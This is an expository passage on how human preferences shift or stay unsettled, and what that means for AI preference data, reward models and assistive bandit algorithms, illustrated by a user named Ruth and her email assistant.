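To revisit her early labels, Ruth could look at all 40 emails again. Alternatively, the assistant can compare the early labels with a rule fitted to the late ones and return only the 8 emails where they conflict. If she had put the chasers in their own group, she could correct all 8 at once by moving that group.

The easier versions could bias Ruth's answers. If the assistant shows her an old chaser and points out that she has been calling such emails pushy, she may agree just to be consistent, like the participant in the EvalGen study. A fairer method would be to mix the 8 early chasers with 8 of the late ones, hide all the old labels, and ask her to judge the 16 emails afresh on another day.

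The blind review needs to include the late chasers because Ruth's second standard might be the worse one. Perhaps she was tired after 40 emails, and tomorrow she would be glad to see a chaser from a colleague. In that case, keeping only the late labels would be the worst of the three options, because the assistant would hide every chaser and have no conflicting labels to make it less certain. Ruth would call all 16 emails fine in the blind review, and the assistant would learn to keep her first standard. If she instead called about half of them pushy, with no visible pattern, the assistant should conclude that she has no settled view and keep showing her the chasers.

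### Did Ruth learn something or just get tired?

A changed standard can be an improvement, as when Ruth notices a distinction she had missed. It can also come from boredom, irritation or the last few emails she happened to read. Both kinds of change can shift labels in one direction, so the symmetry test that flagged six of the nine experts can't distinguish them. If Ruth relabelled all 100 emails by her second standard, 92 labels would stay the same and eight would change from fine to pushy, whether that standard came from a new insight or from irritation.

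A third session would help. If the experts had worked out a better definition by the second session, they should mostly stick to it in the third. If they slipped as rarely as Suh and colleagues' workers, the experts' second and third sets of labels would agree on about 93% of pages. If agreement were around 82% again, with the changes going first one way and then the other, it would look more as if their standards were just fluctuating. The order of the pages in the first session could also help. An expert who settled on a definition early in that session should later disagree mainly with their own first few dozen labels, just as Ruth's eight changes all fall among her first 40 emails.

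People can also settle on an arbitrary answer, as the bidders in the noise auctions did, so stability isn't enough. Varying the starting point is a stronger test here too. Researchers could give two groups the same 100 emails, one group in reverse order, and check whether both label a fresh set the same way. For the proper nouns, they could similarly show graders the output of a better model. Graders who had realised that "all" was too strict would keep the rule "most", while those who had lowered their standard would raise it again.

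The assistant can't learn much about Ruth in particular from either test, since she can't read the same emails for the first time twice. It can ask for her reason and check whether it also applies to the early emails. "People who chase me make me answer in the wrong order" applies equally to the second email and the seventieth, so it supports changing the old labels, whereas "I've had enough of these today" applies only to the late ones. But people can make up reasons afterwards, so the assistant should give more weight to a reason that correctly predicts how she will label chasers she hasn't yet seen.

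On this evidence, the participant who rethought the hashtag rule had made progress, because the question was real and the old rule gave no clear answer to it. The change from "all" to "most" may or may not have been progress, and the same is true of the nine experts' changes. If Ruth had no view on chasers before she started, even the best of these tests can't show that her second standard is closer to the truth. They can show that it lasts, that it doesn't depend on the order of her inbox, and that she can give a reason for it that fits the emails she labelled before she thought of that reason. Most of the tests depend on when Ruth gave each label, so the assistant should record the order of her labels and keep the old ones when she changes her mind.

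## Chat ratings that change when the question is repeated or reworded

Developers rarely ask the people who rate chatbots to judge the same answer twice, so most preference data can't show whether a rater would repeat a judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two datasets for cases where people had judged the same thing, or nearly the same thing, twice.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people in the United States the same 150 requests to an AI assistant and asked them to score, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be if the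 assistant answered each one helpfully and accurately.

Ghafouri and colleagues paired items that were similar in meaning and had been scored by the same person. They measured similarity with a program that gives identical texts a 1, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were 15 or more points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

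### One greeting, three scores

One person in PRISM wrote "Hello", and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A single opinion of the exchange is unlikely to explain all three scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues classify this as a non-attitude. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Later survey researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also found that results change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know".

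The greeting is one of the exact repeats in PRISM, in which the same person scored the same answer by the same model to the same message. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact-repeat pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Category | Pairs | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | The greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
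| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with the user's view of people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The percentages are shares of the inconsistent repeats only, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

The categories also depend heavily on the judgement of the sorters, who considered the type of message, the quality of the reply, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 pairs about opinions, values or writing tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but the type of message was one of the sorting criteria.

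The scores barely distinguish the two largest groups. One person's three scores for the greeting differ by 40, 50 and 90 points, the last being the largest gap among the 44 pairs, so this person probably accounts for three of the 25 non-attitudes. Without those three, the average gap for non-attitudes is 33.3 points, almost the same as for constructed preferences.

### Were they really repeats?

Some of the repeats may come from how PRISM collected its ratings. Up to four models answer a person's first message, and the one with the highest score continues the conversation. It then gives two answers to each later message, and the person scores both. The two answers vary at random, but short replies such as "You're welcome!" can come out the same. Someone who sees the same sentence twice may assume the two must differ, or may move only one slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri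 and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50. If the sliders start in the middle, some of those scores may come from sliders that nobody moved.

That can't fully explain the greeting, which has three scores. But people score a first reply next to replies from other models, so someone with a stable ranking of greetings might give "Hi there!" 100 beside three clumsy ones and 10 beside three charming ones. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so scoring every answer 30 points lower on a bad day does no harm. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring on a scale adds some noise to each person's ratings.

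In PRISM, the message was the same in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the answer was the same in only 65. In the other pairs, people may have had good reason to score the two answers differently.

Even the figure of 19.9% is uncertain. In a later check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of the larger set are inconsistent. They don't explain the difference. The larger set may include different models' answers to the same first message, which people ought to score differently, since up to four answers to each of 8,011 messages would give up to 48,066 such pairs.

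The average gap they report for the 683 pairs, 23.7 points, also seems too large. If only 136 pairs had gaps of 15 points or more, those gaps would have to average at least 63 points to produce that overall average, but the 44 exact repeats averaged 35 points. The individual contradictions are real, but it is unclear how common they are in PRISM.

### The same request in other words

The 35.7% in PluriHarms comes from only seven pairs of requests. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of several thousand requests in 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. From these they chose 150 requests, with at most two from any set of versions. Two requests may therefore be similar because the model wrote one as a more harmful version of the other.

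One researcher judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one request was more harmful than the other. By that judgment, about 106 of the 240 large gaps came from people who gave the more harmful request the higher score, as a careful rater should. Ghafouri and colleagues also give a stricter count, which includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests and gaps of more than 15 points where the less harmful request got the higher score. By that count, 78 of 673 pairs of scores, or 11.6%, were inconsistent.

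For the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of people's paired scores were more than 30 points apart.

| What both requests ask about | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

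One person scored the two wordings of the reactor request 100 and 0. The average also fell by about 15 points from the first wording to the second, and recruiting more raters would not remove that difference. For the app, about 20 of 90 people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average stayed almost the same because scores moved in both directions. Those changes matter to a developer who wants to tailor an assistant to each rater, but not to one who only needs the average.

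However, the reactor requests may not be equivalent. The first refers to ignoring alarms, and the second to maximising power output. A rater could reasonably think the first shows worse intentions, in which case the 15 points would reflect a real distinction.

### Had the raters stopped reading?

A simpler explanation is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. But Li and colleagues used only three checks in a task that typically took about an hour, and excluded 8 of 108 people for failing one. Someone who doesn't read one request in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three checks. That person would miss at least one request in 19% of pairs, slightly more than the share with gaps above 30 points.

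The Goldman Sachs requests are better evidence against this explanation. Everyone saw the requests in a random order, so inattention should have affected this pair about as often as the other two. Only 5% of people gave this pair scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% and 24% for the others. Unless people skim technical requests more, most of the large gaps in the other two pairs probably come from the wording or the difficulty of the judgement.

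Planned repeats avoid many of the problems with these accidental ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate if they always had a fixed preference but chose against it 20% of the time, or if they had a firm preference in 36% of the comparisons and guessed in the rest. Choices rated only "slightly better" were less stable, so the study tested its models only on "much better" choices.

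People can be much more consistent when they judge how similar two answers are instead of which one they prefer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) collected similarity ratings and repeated some pairs after a long delay and in reverse order. Each person's ratings were very stable. Different people agreed much less with each other, especially about whether two answers were similar in meaning. So disagreement between raters doesn't show that any of them lacks a view.

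### Harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. But they measure inconsistency differently, as the variation in a person's scores across different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variation across random requests.

Suppose Ann scores five requests about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because they range from a worried parent's question to an obviously dangerous one. Bob scores all five 90. If Ann's scores on random requests vary as much, her ratio is 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Bob's ratio is 0, which counts as consistent, even though Ann may have read the requests more carefully.

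The 18.6% also seems to combine two results. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority whether each of 150 requests scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all the raters, panels of the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels of the less consistent half on 11. Those add up to 28 requests, or almost 19%. Filtering out the less consistent raters changed the verdict on only 17 requests, or 11%.

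Even 11% may be too high, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. If 55% of all raters would score a request above 50, a random panel of five votes the other way about 41% of the time. To show that consistency matters, the researchers would have to compare their result with what they get from dropping half the raters at random.

The more consistent half gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.2 as the shift from filtering. Filtering would still make the average verdict stricter. The ratio may favour strict raters if they score nearly everything on a dangerous theme close to 100, which leaves little room for variation.

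Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model. One way to test this is to train one model on all the labels and another on the filtered ones, then compare their predictions. If the test labels came only from consistent raters, the comparison would favor the filtered model, which learned from similar people. A fairer test would compare how well the two models predict what a new group of people choose after having time to think.

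### Different crowds, the same reward

As with Ruth's hundred choices between two reminders, the reward gap for a crowd can't show how settled the raters' views were. Suppose 100 raters each compare answers A and B once, and 75 choose A. The Bradley-Terry model turns that split into a gap between the two rewards, $\Delta r = r_A - r_B$:

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

Several different groups of raters could produce this split, and the reward gap is 1.1 in every case. Everyone may weakly prefer A and choose it three times out of four. Or 75 people may always choose A while 25 always choose B. The choice may also depend on the wording, with everyone choosing A when asked which answer is more useful and B when asked which is kinder, and 75 people happening to get the first question. Finally, half the raters may prefer A while the other half have no view and guess.

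The developer could tell these crowds apart by asking everyone again, first with the same wording and then with the other. The table shows how many people would repeat their first answer.

| The crowd | Same wording | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans weakly towards A | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 75 always choose A, 25 always choose B | 100% | 100% |
| The wording decides | 100% | 0% |
| Half prefer A, half guess | 75% | 75% |

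Real crowds mix people with firm preferences, weak preferences and no view, so repeating the question once may not be enough to tell them apart. If each person answered ten times, people who lean weakly toward A would each choose it about seven or eight times. In a crowd split evenly between people who firmly prefer A and people with no view, half would choose A every time and the other half about five times. An "unsure" option would also help, because people with no view could choose it.

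Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answers. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They also recommend writing 10 to 15% of items in two equivalent wordings, which takes more skill than repeating items, as the reactor requests show.

These differences matter once developers use the reward to tune a language model. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's idealised formula, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the gap is ln 3 and the penalty is 0.5, the odds rise ninefold. If the penalty is 0.1, they rise about 59,000-fold, and the model almost never gives answer B. Few people will mind if everyone leans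 weakly towards A. If a quarter firmly prefer B, they will rarely get the answer they want. If the wording determined people's choices, asking 75 people the other question would have taught the model to avoid A.

The rater's state of mind could have the same effect as the wording. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. In one of their illustrations, strained raters supply a fifth of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a reply. An even split would then become 53 to 47, and the reward gap would rise from zero to about 0.12.

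This is a proposal for an audit, and its numbers are made up. Most evidence of strain comes from people who moderate disturbing content, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels. The audit would check whether labels drift during a working session or after a run of distressing prompts, which requires a record of when each rater gave each label and what they had seen before it.

### Whose target is it?

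Whether an unsettled rater is a problem depends on what the rater's answers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, so that their answers count because of who they represent.

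Suppose the company that makes Ruth's email assistant pays her to choose between a curt reminder and a friendly one, and she has no settled view.

If Ruth's job is to extend the designers' judgement, she needs to know what they want, and her own taste doesn't matter. If she hesitates, their instructions are probably incomplete. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this category because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and screened raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. This works for Ruth as long as the designers have made up their minds. If their criteria change as they see more reminders, she will faithfully pass on those changes in her ratings.

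If Ruth is judging a fact, such as whether a reminder gives the right deadline, having no view means she doesn't know. She should be able to say so, and the company should ask someone who does know. Guesses do limited damage if they are independent. If 60% of raters know the deadline and the rest flip a coin, 80% will be right on average, and a majority vote among many raters will almost certainly be right. But if the wording pushes all the guessers towards the same wrong answer, only 60% will be right, and the majority would be wrong if fewer than half the raters knew the deadline.

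When the company wants to know what a community prefers, it should count people who, like Ruth, have no view. In the crowd where half prefer A and half guess, a forced choice makes it look as if a quarter prefer B, although nobody does. Dropping the guessers would make it look as if everyone prefers A. The company should report that half prefer A and half don't mind, which it can only do if it offered "unsure" as an answer.

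Coyne compares raters who serve as an authority to a small legislature. One rater has no authority alone, but a random or representative group may have some if the company agrees to be guided by it. On this view, Ruth doesn't need to have an opinion beforehand. She may form one while considering the question, as a legislator might during a debate, and that constructed preference can be a good vote. But if her vote depends on the wording, the person who wrote the question has taken over some of her authority. She needs to have time to think, see both wordings, and be allowed to abstain.

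Filtering out inconsistent raters is hardest to justify when their ratings help decide what a model should allow. The half of the PluriHarms raters that Ghafouri and colleagues classify as less consistent also judged requests to be less harmful than the other half did. A company that removed them to improve data quality would therefore exclude the more permissive raters from that decision.

The same company may need raters in several roles. Coyne recommends separate procedures for different questions, with raters serving as extension for matters of style, as evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and as authority for political controversies. Many instructions leave the role unclear. If Ruth has to judge whether a reply is "helpful", she may think of company policy for one reply and her own taste for the next. Her scores could then contradict each other even if she is sure of both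 the policy and her taste. This may be what happened with the reply about Kanye West, since PRISM deliberately gave people no guidelines on what makes a good answer. A person who thinks assistants should stay neutral, but finds neutral answers dull, could sincerely give that reply both 87 and 54.

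## Helping a person who is still learning what they like

Unlike a paid rater, who scores a reply and moves on, someone who uses an assistant every day has to live with what they ask for, and may find out from experience that they wanted something else. Chan and colleagues, whose desk-organising robot was discussed earlier as a way to tell learning from slips, built their model to work out how a machine could help such a person.

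Suppose Ruth's assistant can deliver her email as it arrives or in one digest at noon. Every day goes like this:

1. Ruth suggests one of the two.
2. The assistant sees her suggestion and decides which one to use. It may overrule her.
3. Ruth finds out whether the day went well. The assistant doesn't.

The assistant has a record of everything Ruth asked for and everything it did, but not of whether she was pleased. Ruth learns whether an option pleases her only by trying it. Chan and colleagues call this an *assistive multi-armed bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose average payout a player can learn only by playing it. Each option pleases Ruth by a fixed amount on average, so her preference exists but is undiscovered, and she has to teach it to the assistant before she knows it herself.

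The usual way to score such a problem is *regret*, the reward that the pair lose by not using the best option every time. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option used on day $t$, the regret after $T$ days is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

A good day counts as 1 and a bad day as 0. If half of Ruth's days go well when email arrives as usual and 70% would go well with the digest, then a hundred days of ordinary email add up to 20 units of regret, or 20 fewer good days on average. She knows the first figure from long experience, but she has never tried the digest. Regret compares averages, so luck doesn't affect it. An assistant succeeds in the long run if the regret per day shrinks to zero, which means the pair use the best option almost all the time.

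### A person who knows can teach

An earlier model assumes that the person already knows their own reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to that function, but the robot doesn't know it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behavior, assuming they pursue the reward efficiently. In the cooperative version, the person can also choose a slightly less efficient action because it teaches the robot more.

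In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own two items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

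The same thing happened in simulations of a robot on a grid with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An efficient demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there. One designed to teach also visited other good areas, and the robot did better after learning from it.

All this assumes that the person knows $\theta$ is 0.49. Few people can say whether they like durian before they have eaten it, and if Ruth had never used a staple, she might make two just to see what they were like. The robot would still make 90. Lawrence Chan, who was first author on the bandit paper, recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026) that the project began with this objection. Dropping the assumption makes the robot's calculation much harder. In the 2016 model, the robot only has to estimate what the person values. Without the assumption, it has to estimate what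 she currently believes she values, which depends on experiences it can't see.

### When counting suggestions is enough

If Ruth does know that the digest is better and merely slips now and then, the assistant's job is easy. It can count her suggestions and use whichever she has made most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the arrangement lasts. For two options the limit is

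$$\frac{\mu^* - \mu}{(\sqrt{f^*}-\sqrt{f})^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the worse option, and $f^*$ and $f$ are the shares of her suggestions that go to the better and the worse one. If Ruth asks for the digest 80% of the time, the limit is 1, so her slips cost her at most one good day on average, ever. If she asks for it only 60% of the time, the limit is about 10. A person who has to find the best option alone can't have such a guarantee, since on some problems their regret must keep growing, at least with the logarithm of time. So it is easier to help someone who knows than to find things out for yourself.

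Now suppose Ruth doesn't know which option is best, but most often suggests whatever has gone best for her so far. The assistant can still help, even though it never sees the results. On most days it follows her most frequent suggestion. On the other days it uses a particular option regardless of what she suggests, and these days become rarer but never stop. Every option keeps getting tried, so Ruth's averages become accurate and she comes to suggest the best option most often. The forced days become a negligible share of the total, so the average regret per day becomes negligible too.

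The theorem does not specify a schedule. For example, the assistant could force the digest on every day whose number is a square, which is 25 of the first 625 days. If the digest is worse than ordinary email by the same margin, with 30% good days, Ruth would lose 5 good days on average over those 25 days. If it is better and she never tries it, she would lose 125 good days over the full 625. If it is better but the first try goes badly, there is only about a 3% chance that its average will still be below one half after 25 tries.

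The assistant in the proof adapts slowly, though, because it counts old suggestions as heavily as new ones. If Ruth comes to prefer the digest on day 200, the assistant may not follow her until about day 400. Giving more weight to recent suggestions would speed this up but would also make it follow more of her slips.

### One bad day

Copying the most frequent suggestion works if Ruth already knows what she likes, but Chan and colleagues prove that it can fail permanently if she is still learning. They don't give a numerical example, but Ruth's two options show how the proof works.

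On the first day she is curious and suggests the digest, and the assistant agrees. There is a 30% chance that the day goes badly. If it does, her average for the digest is 0, and she knows ordinary email gives her 0.5, so on the second day she suggests ordinary email. She has now suggested each option once, and the assistant breaks the tie in favour of her latest suggestion. She continues to suggest ordinary email and the assistant keeps agreeing to it, so she never gets another digest that could change her mind.

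In these cases Ruth loses 0.2 good days every day. They happen at least 30% of the time, so the expected loss is at least $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ good days per day, and waiting doesn't reduce it. Delaney and colleagues explained a lifelong dislike of celeriac in the same way, but here a machine has helped to preserve the dislike.

After 1,000 days, the record would contain one request for the digest and 999 for ordinary email. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would strongly favour ordinary email, the worse option, putting it ahead by $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$.

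The copying assistant doesn't cause Ruth's mistake in this example. If she were left alone and stuck with the digest as long as its average was at least one half, she would still have a 3 in 7 (43%) chance of eventually giving it up. The assistant does slightly better, because after a good start it is slow to follow her when she first turns away from the digest. But it doesn't give her the second, third and fourth tries that would have corrected her mistake. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), Chan calls this the paper's main result and puts it more strongly, saying that a robot that doesn't respect someone's learning process may prevent them from learning what they prefer. That can also happen to Ruth, if the robot starts overruling her before she has finished experimenting.

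### A poor chooser who is easy to help

Chan and colleagues show that the pair does not always do better when Ruth is better at learning. They show this with an old strategy called *win-stay-lose-shift*, in which Ruth repeats the last option if the day went well and switches if it went badly.

Used alone, this is a poor way to choose, because Ruth never stops switching. She switches away from the digest after 30% of the days she uses it and from ordinary email after 50%, so in the long run she spends 37.5% of her time on ordinary email and keeps losing an average of 0.075 good days per day.

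But the assistant can infer from her requests whether the previous day went well, which it can't see directly. If yesterday was a digest day, it went well if she asks for the digest again and badly if she asks for ordinary email. The assistant can record that result, ignore the request, and choose today's option by any method, including the best one known. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as an ideal learner who observes every reward directly. The assistant does need to know that Ruth is following this rule. If it took her requests at face value, it would infer that she was changing her mind every few days.

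Ruth could use an even simpler strategy, making no suggestions and pressing one button after a good day and another after a bad one. This works equally well, and it resembles the teacher in Jog and Loh's work who forwards raw readings instead of a current best guess. Chan wrote in 2026 that the result now seems fairly obvious. It is still useful because many products record what people choose but not how the choice turned out.

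A further theorem puts a minimum on how much Ruth's behaviour has to reveal. If there are $N$ equally likely candidates for the best option, and the assistant is to pick a wrong one with a probability of at most $f$, her suggestions must carry at least

$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which is best. For 16 options and a 5% error rate, that is 2.8 bits. For two options, the formula gives less than zero and so demands nothing. Her suggestions can't carry this information unless she has it, which is another reason why the assistant has to make sure that she tries things.

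### Fifty rounds with a simulated person

Chan and colleagues then tested the theory in computer simulations. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds and had four options, each with a randomly drawn chance of paying 1. The best of four such options pays 0.8 on average, so someone who knew it from the start would earn about 40 in total. Five kinds of simulated person learned by different rules, and a sixth knew the best option but sometimes chose another. For each kind, a neural network learned by trial and error how to assist.

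With assistance, the person who followed win-stay-lose-shift, a bad strategy, had a regret of 3.5. That was close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy, a near-optimal calculation called the Gittins index.

The next table shows how much reward the robot added over the 50 rounds. The first column of figures is for a robot trained on the kind of person it is helping. The other two are for a robot that assumes everyone knows the best option and one that assumes everyone is "mostly greedy", meaning they pick whatever has looked best so far 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random.

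| How the simulated person chooses | Right model | Assumes they know | Assumes mostly greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit (favours options that might turn out very good) | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
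| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |
| Knows the best option, sometimes slips | +1.46 | +1.46 | +0.24 |

When the robot correctly assumed that the person was still learning what they liked, it helped every learner except the Gittins learner, who had almost nothing to gain and lost a little because the robot's training was only approximate. When the robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew what they liked, four of the five learners did worse than with no robot. The mostly greedy learner lost nearly 4 out of a possible 40.

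Wrongly assuming that a person knows what they like does much more harm than wrongly assuming that they are still learning. If a robot assumes that someone is still learning when they already know, they gain 0.24 instead of 1.46, a loss of 1.22. If it assumes that a mostly greedy learner already knows, the loss is 6.08. For all five learners, the robot that assumed a mostly greedy learner did better than the one that assumed a person who already knew what they liked. On this evidence, a developer who can't tell which kind of user they have should assume that the user is still learning.

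In a separate test, a robot watched a person's first five choices without helping and inferred the payouts from them. Assuming that the person already knew the payouts made the robot's estimates worse for all five learners. For three of them, the estimates were less accurate than the robot's starting guess.

### Taking turns, or letting the robot go first

In the arrangement so far, Ruth speaks and the assistant decides. Chan and colleagues also tried two other arrangements. In the *turn-taking* version, the person and the robot alternate, and each one's choice takes effect. This is harder in some ways, because the robot has to act in the early rounds, when it has seen little, and the person still has to act in the late rounds, when the best option may be clear and a mistake can only do harm. In the *robot-first* version, the robot either acts or lets the person act, and it sees the person's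 choice only when it lets them act.

The results were much the same. In both versions, help reduced regret for people who were mostly greedy, used win-stay-lose-shift, or used the upper credible limit. Assuming that the person already knew what they liked did harm in almost every case. Win-stay-lose-shift lost some of its advantage because the robot could no longer hear a suggestion and then do something else.

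The robot's strategy is also easy to see in the robot-first version. It first tries each option equally often, so the person can learn what each is like. Then it lets the person choose and watches what they pick. For the remaining rounds, it uses the option it thinks is best, based on those choices. The robot trained with people who already know what they like skips the first stage.

For Ruth, this would mean that the assistant varies how it delivers her mail for a few weeks, lets her decide for a few more, and then keeps to a settled routine. Learning theorists usually ask who should choose the items. Suh and colleagues asked this about car prices, where a teacher who knew the limit did best to go first. Here the assistant goes first, to give Ruth the experience she needs in order to teach, and it doesn't try to learn from her yet.

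### Real people at slot machines

Every person in these experiments was a short computer program, as Chan and colleagues say. Each robot practised on about half a million of these simulated people, whose rewards the training program could read directly. Nobody could train a robot on real people this way, so it would have to practise on simulated people and then help someone who learns differently. The table shows that robots can perform badly under this mismatch.

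Chan wrote in 2026 that almost nobody in AI safety had built on the work. Models of this kind were hard to apply to large systems, and developers had meanwhile settled on training a reward model from preference labels, which does not explicitly account for the person's uncertainty. Chan thought the paper would have been stronger with fewer theorems and one simple application to data from real people. One follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), made the robot's task easier by letting it see what kind of outcome each option produced, so it only had to learn how much the person valued each kind. In Ruth's case, the assistant would see that the digest had made her miss a meeting, and would have to work out how much she minded.

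The closest test with real people came from some of the same researchers. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six imaginary slot machines online, with 30 pulls per game. Each pull gave between 0 and 4 points. People played one game alone and four with a "robot" adviser that used a different algorithm each time. In the games with the robot, players said which machine they wanted, saw the robot's suggestion, and then made the final choice.

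| Adviser | Average regret of the algorithm playing alone |
|---|---|
| UCB, which favours machines it has tried less | 23 |
| UCB that explores less as the end approaches | 22 |
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | 36 |
| Greedy, with 90% random choices | 40 |

People playing alone also had an average regret of 23, and only the second adviser helped them do better. Playing alone, that adviser beat ordinary UCB by just one point, but the people it advised finished six points ahead of those advised by ordinary UCB. Ordinary UCB beat the first greedy algorithm by 13 points when each played alone, yet people did about equally well with either as an adviser. So an algorithm that plays well isn't necessarily a good adviser. Chan and colleagues similarly found that a good learner isn't necessarily easy to help.

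The players switched to the robot's suggestion on the spot only about 4% of the time, or roughly once a game. The advice seems to have worked later. Without help, people took 5.4 pulls on average to try a machine that the best adviser would have suggested, compared with fewer than two with help. An assistant that measured its usefulness by how often Ruth accepted a suggestion would have missed nearly all of this effect.

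Pandya and colleagues also sorted the players by hand into two groups. The 21 people who explored first and then settled down had a regret of 16 with the best adviser, well below the adviser's own 22, and 57% of them had their best game with it. Among the 31 who kept exploring, 39% had their best game with the first greedy algorithm and only 16% with the best adviser. Pandya and colleagues conclude that people do better with an adviser that explores the way they do, but the evidence is thin. The researchers formed the groups after seeing the data, each person played only one game with each adviser, and the two advisers produced about the same average regret in the second group.

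Unlike in the assistive bandit, the robot in this experiment saw every payout and the person had the last word. The rewards were also points, and the players already knew that 4 points are better than 0. They were learning about the machines, whereas Ruth has to learn about her own taste. The study therefore gives some evidence about how people respond to a helper while they explore, but a test of the assistive bandit would need rewards that only the player can feel, such as foods, noises or ways of receiving email.

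### When the preference moves

In the bandit, Ruth's tastes stay fixed while she discovers them. Newer work on assistance games, the current name for the 2016 model, studies the opposite case, in which she always knows what she wants but it keeps changing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the preference can change every round. The person sees it and acts. The assistant sees only the action, responds, and then learns what reward the two of them earned.

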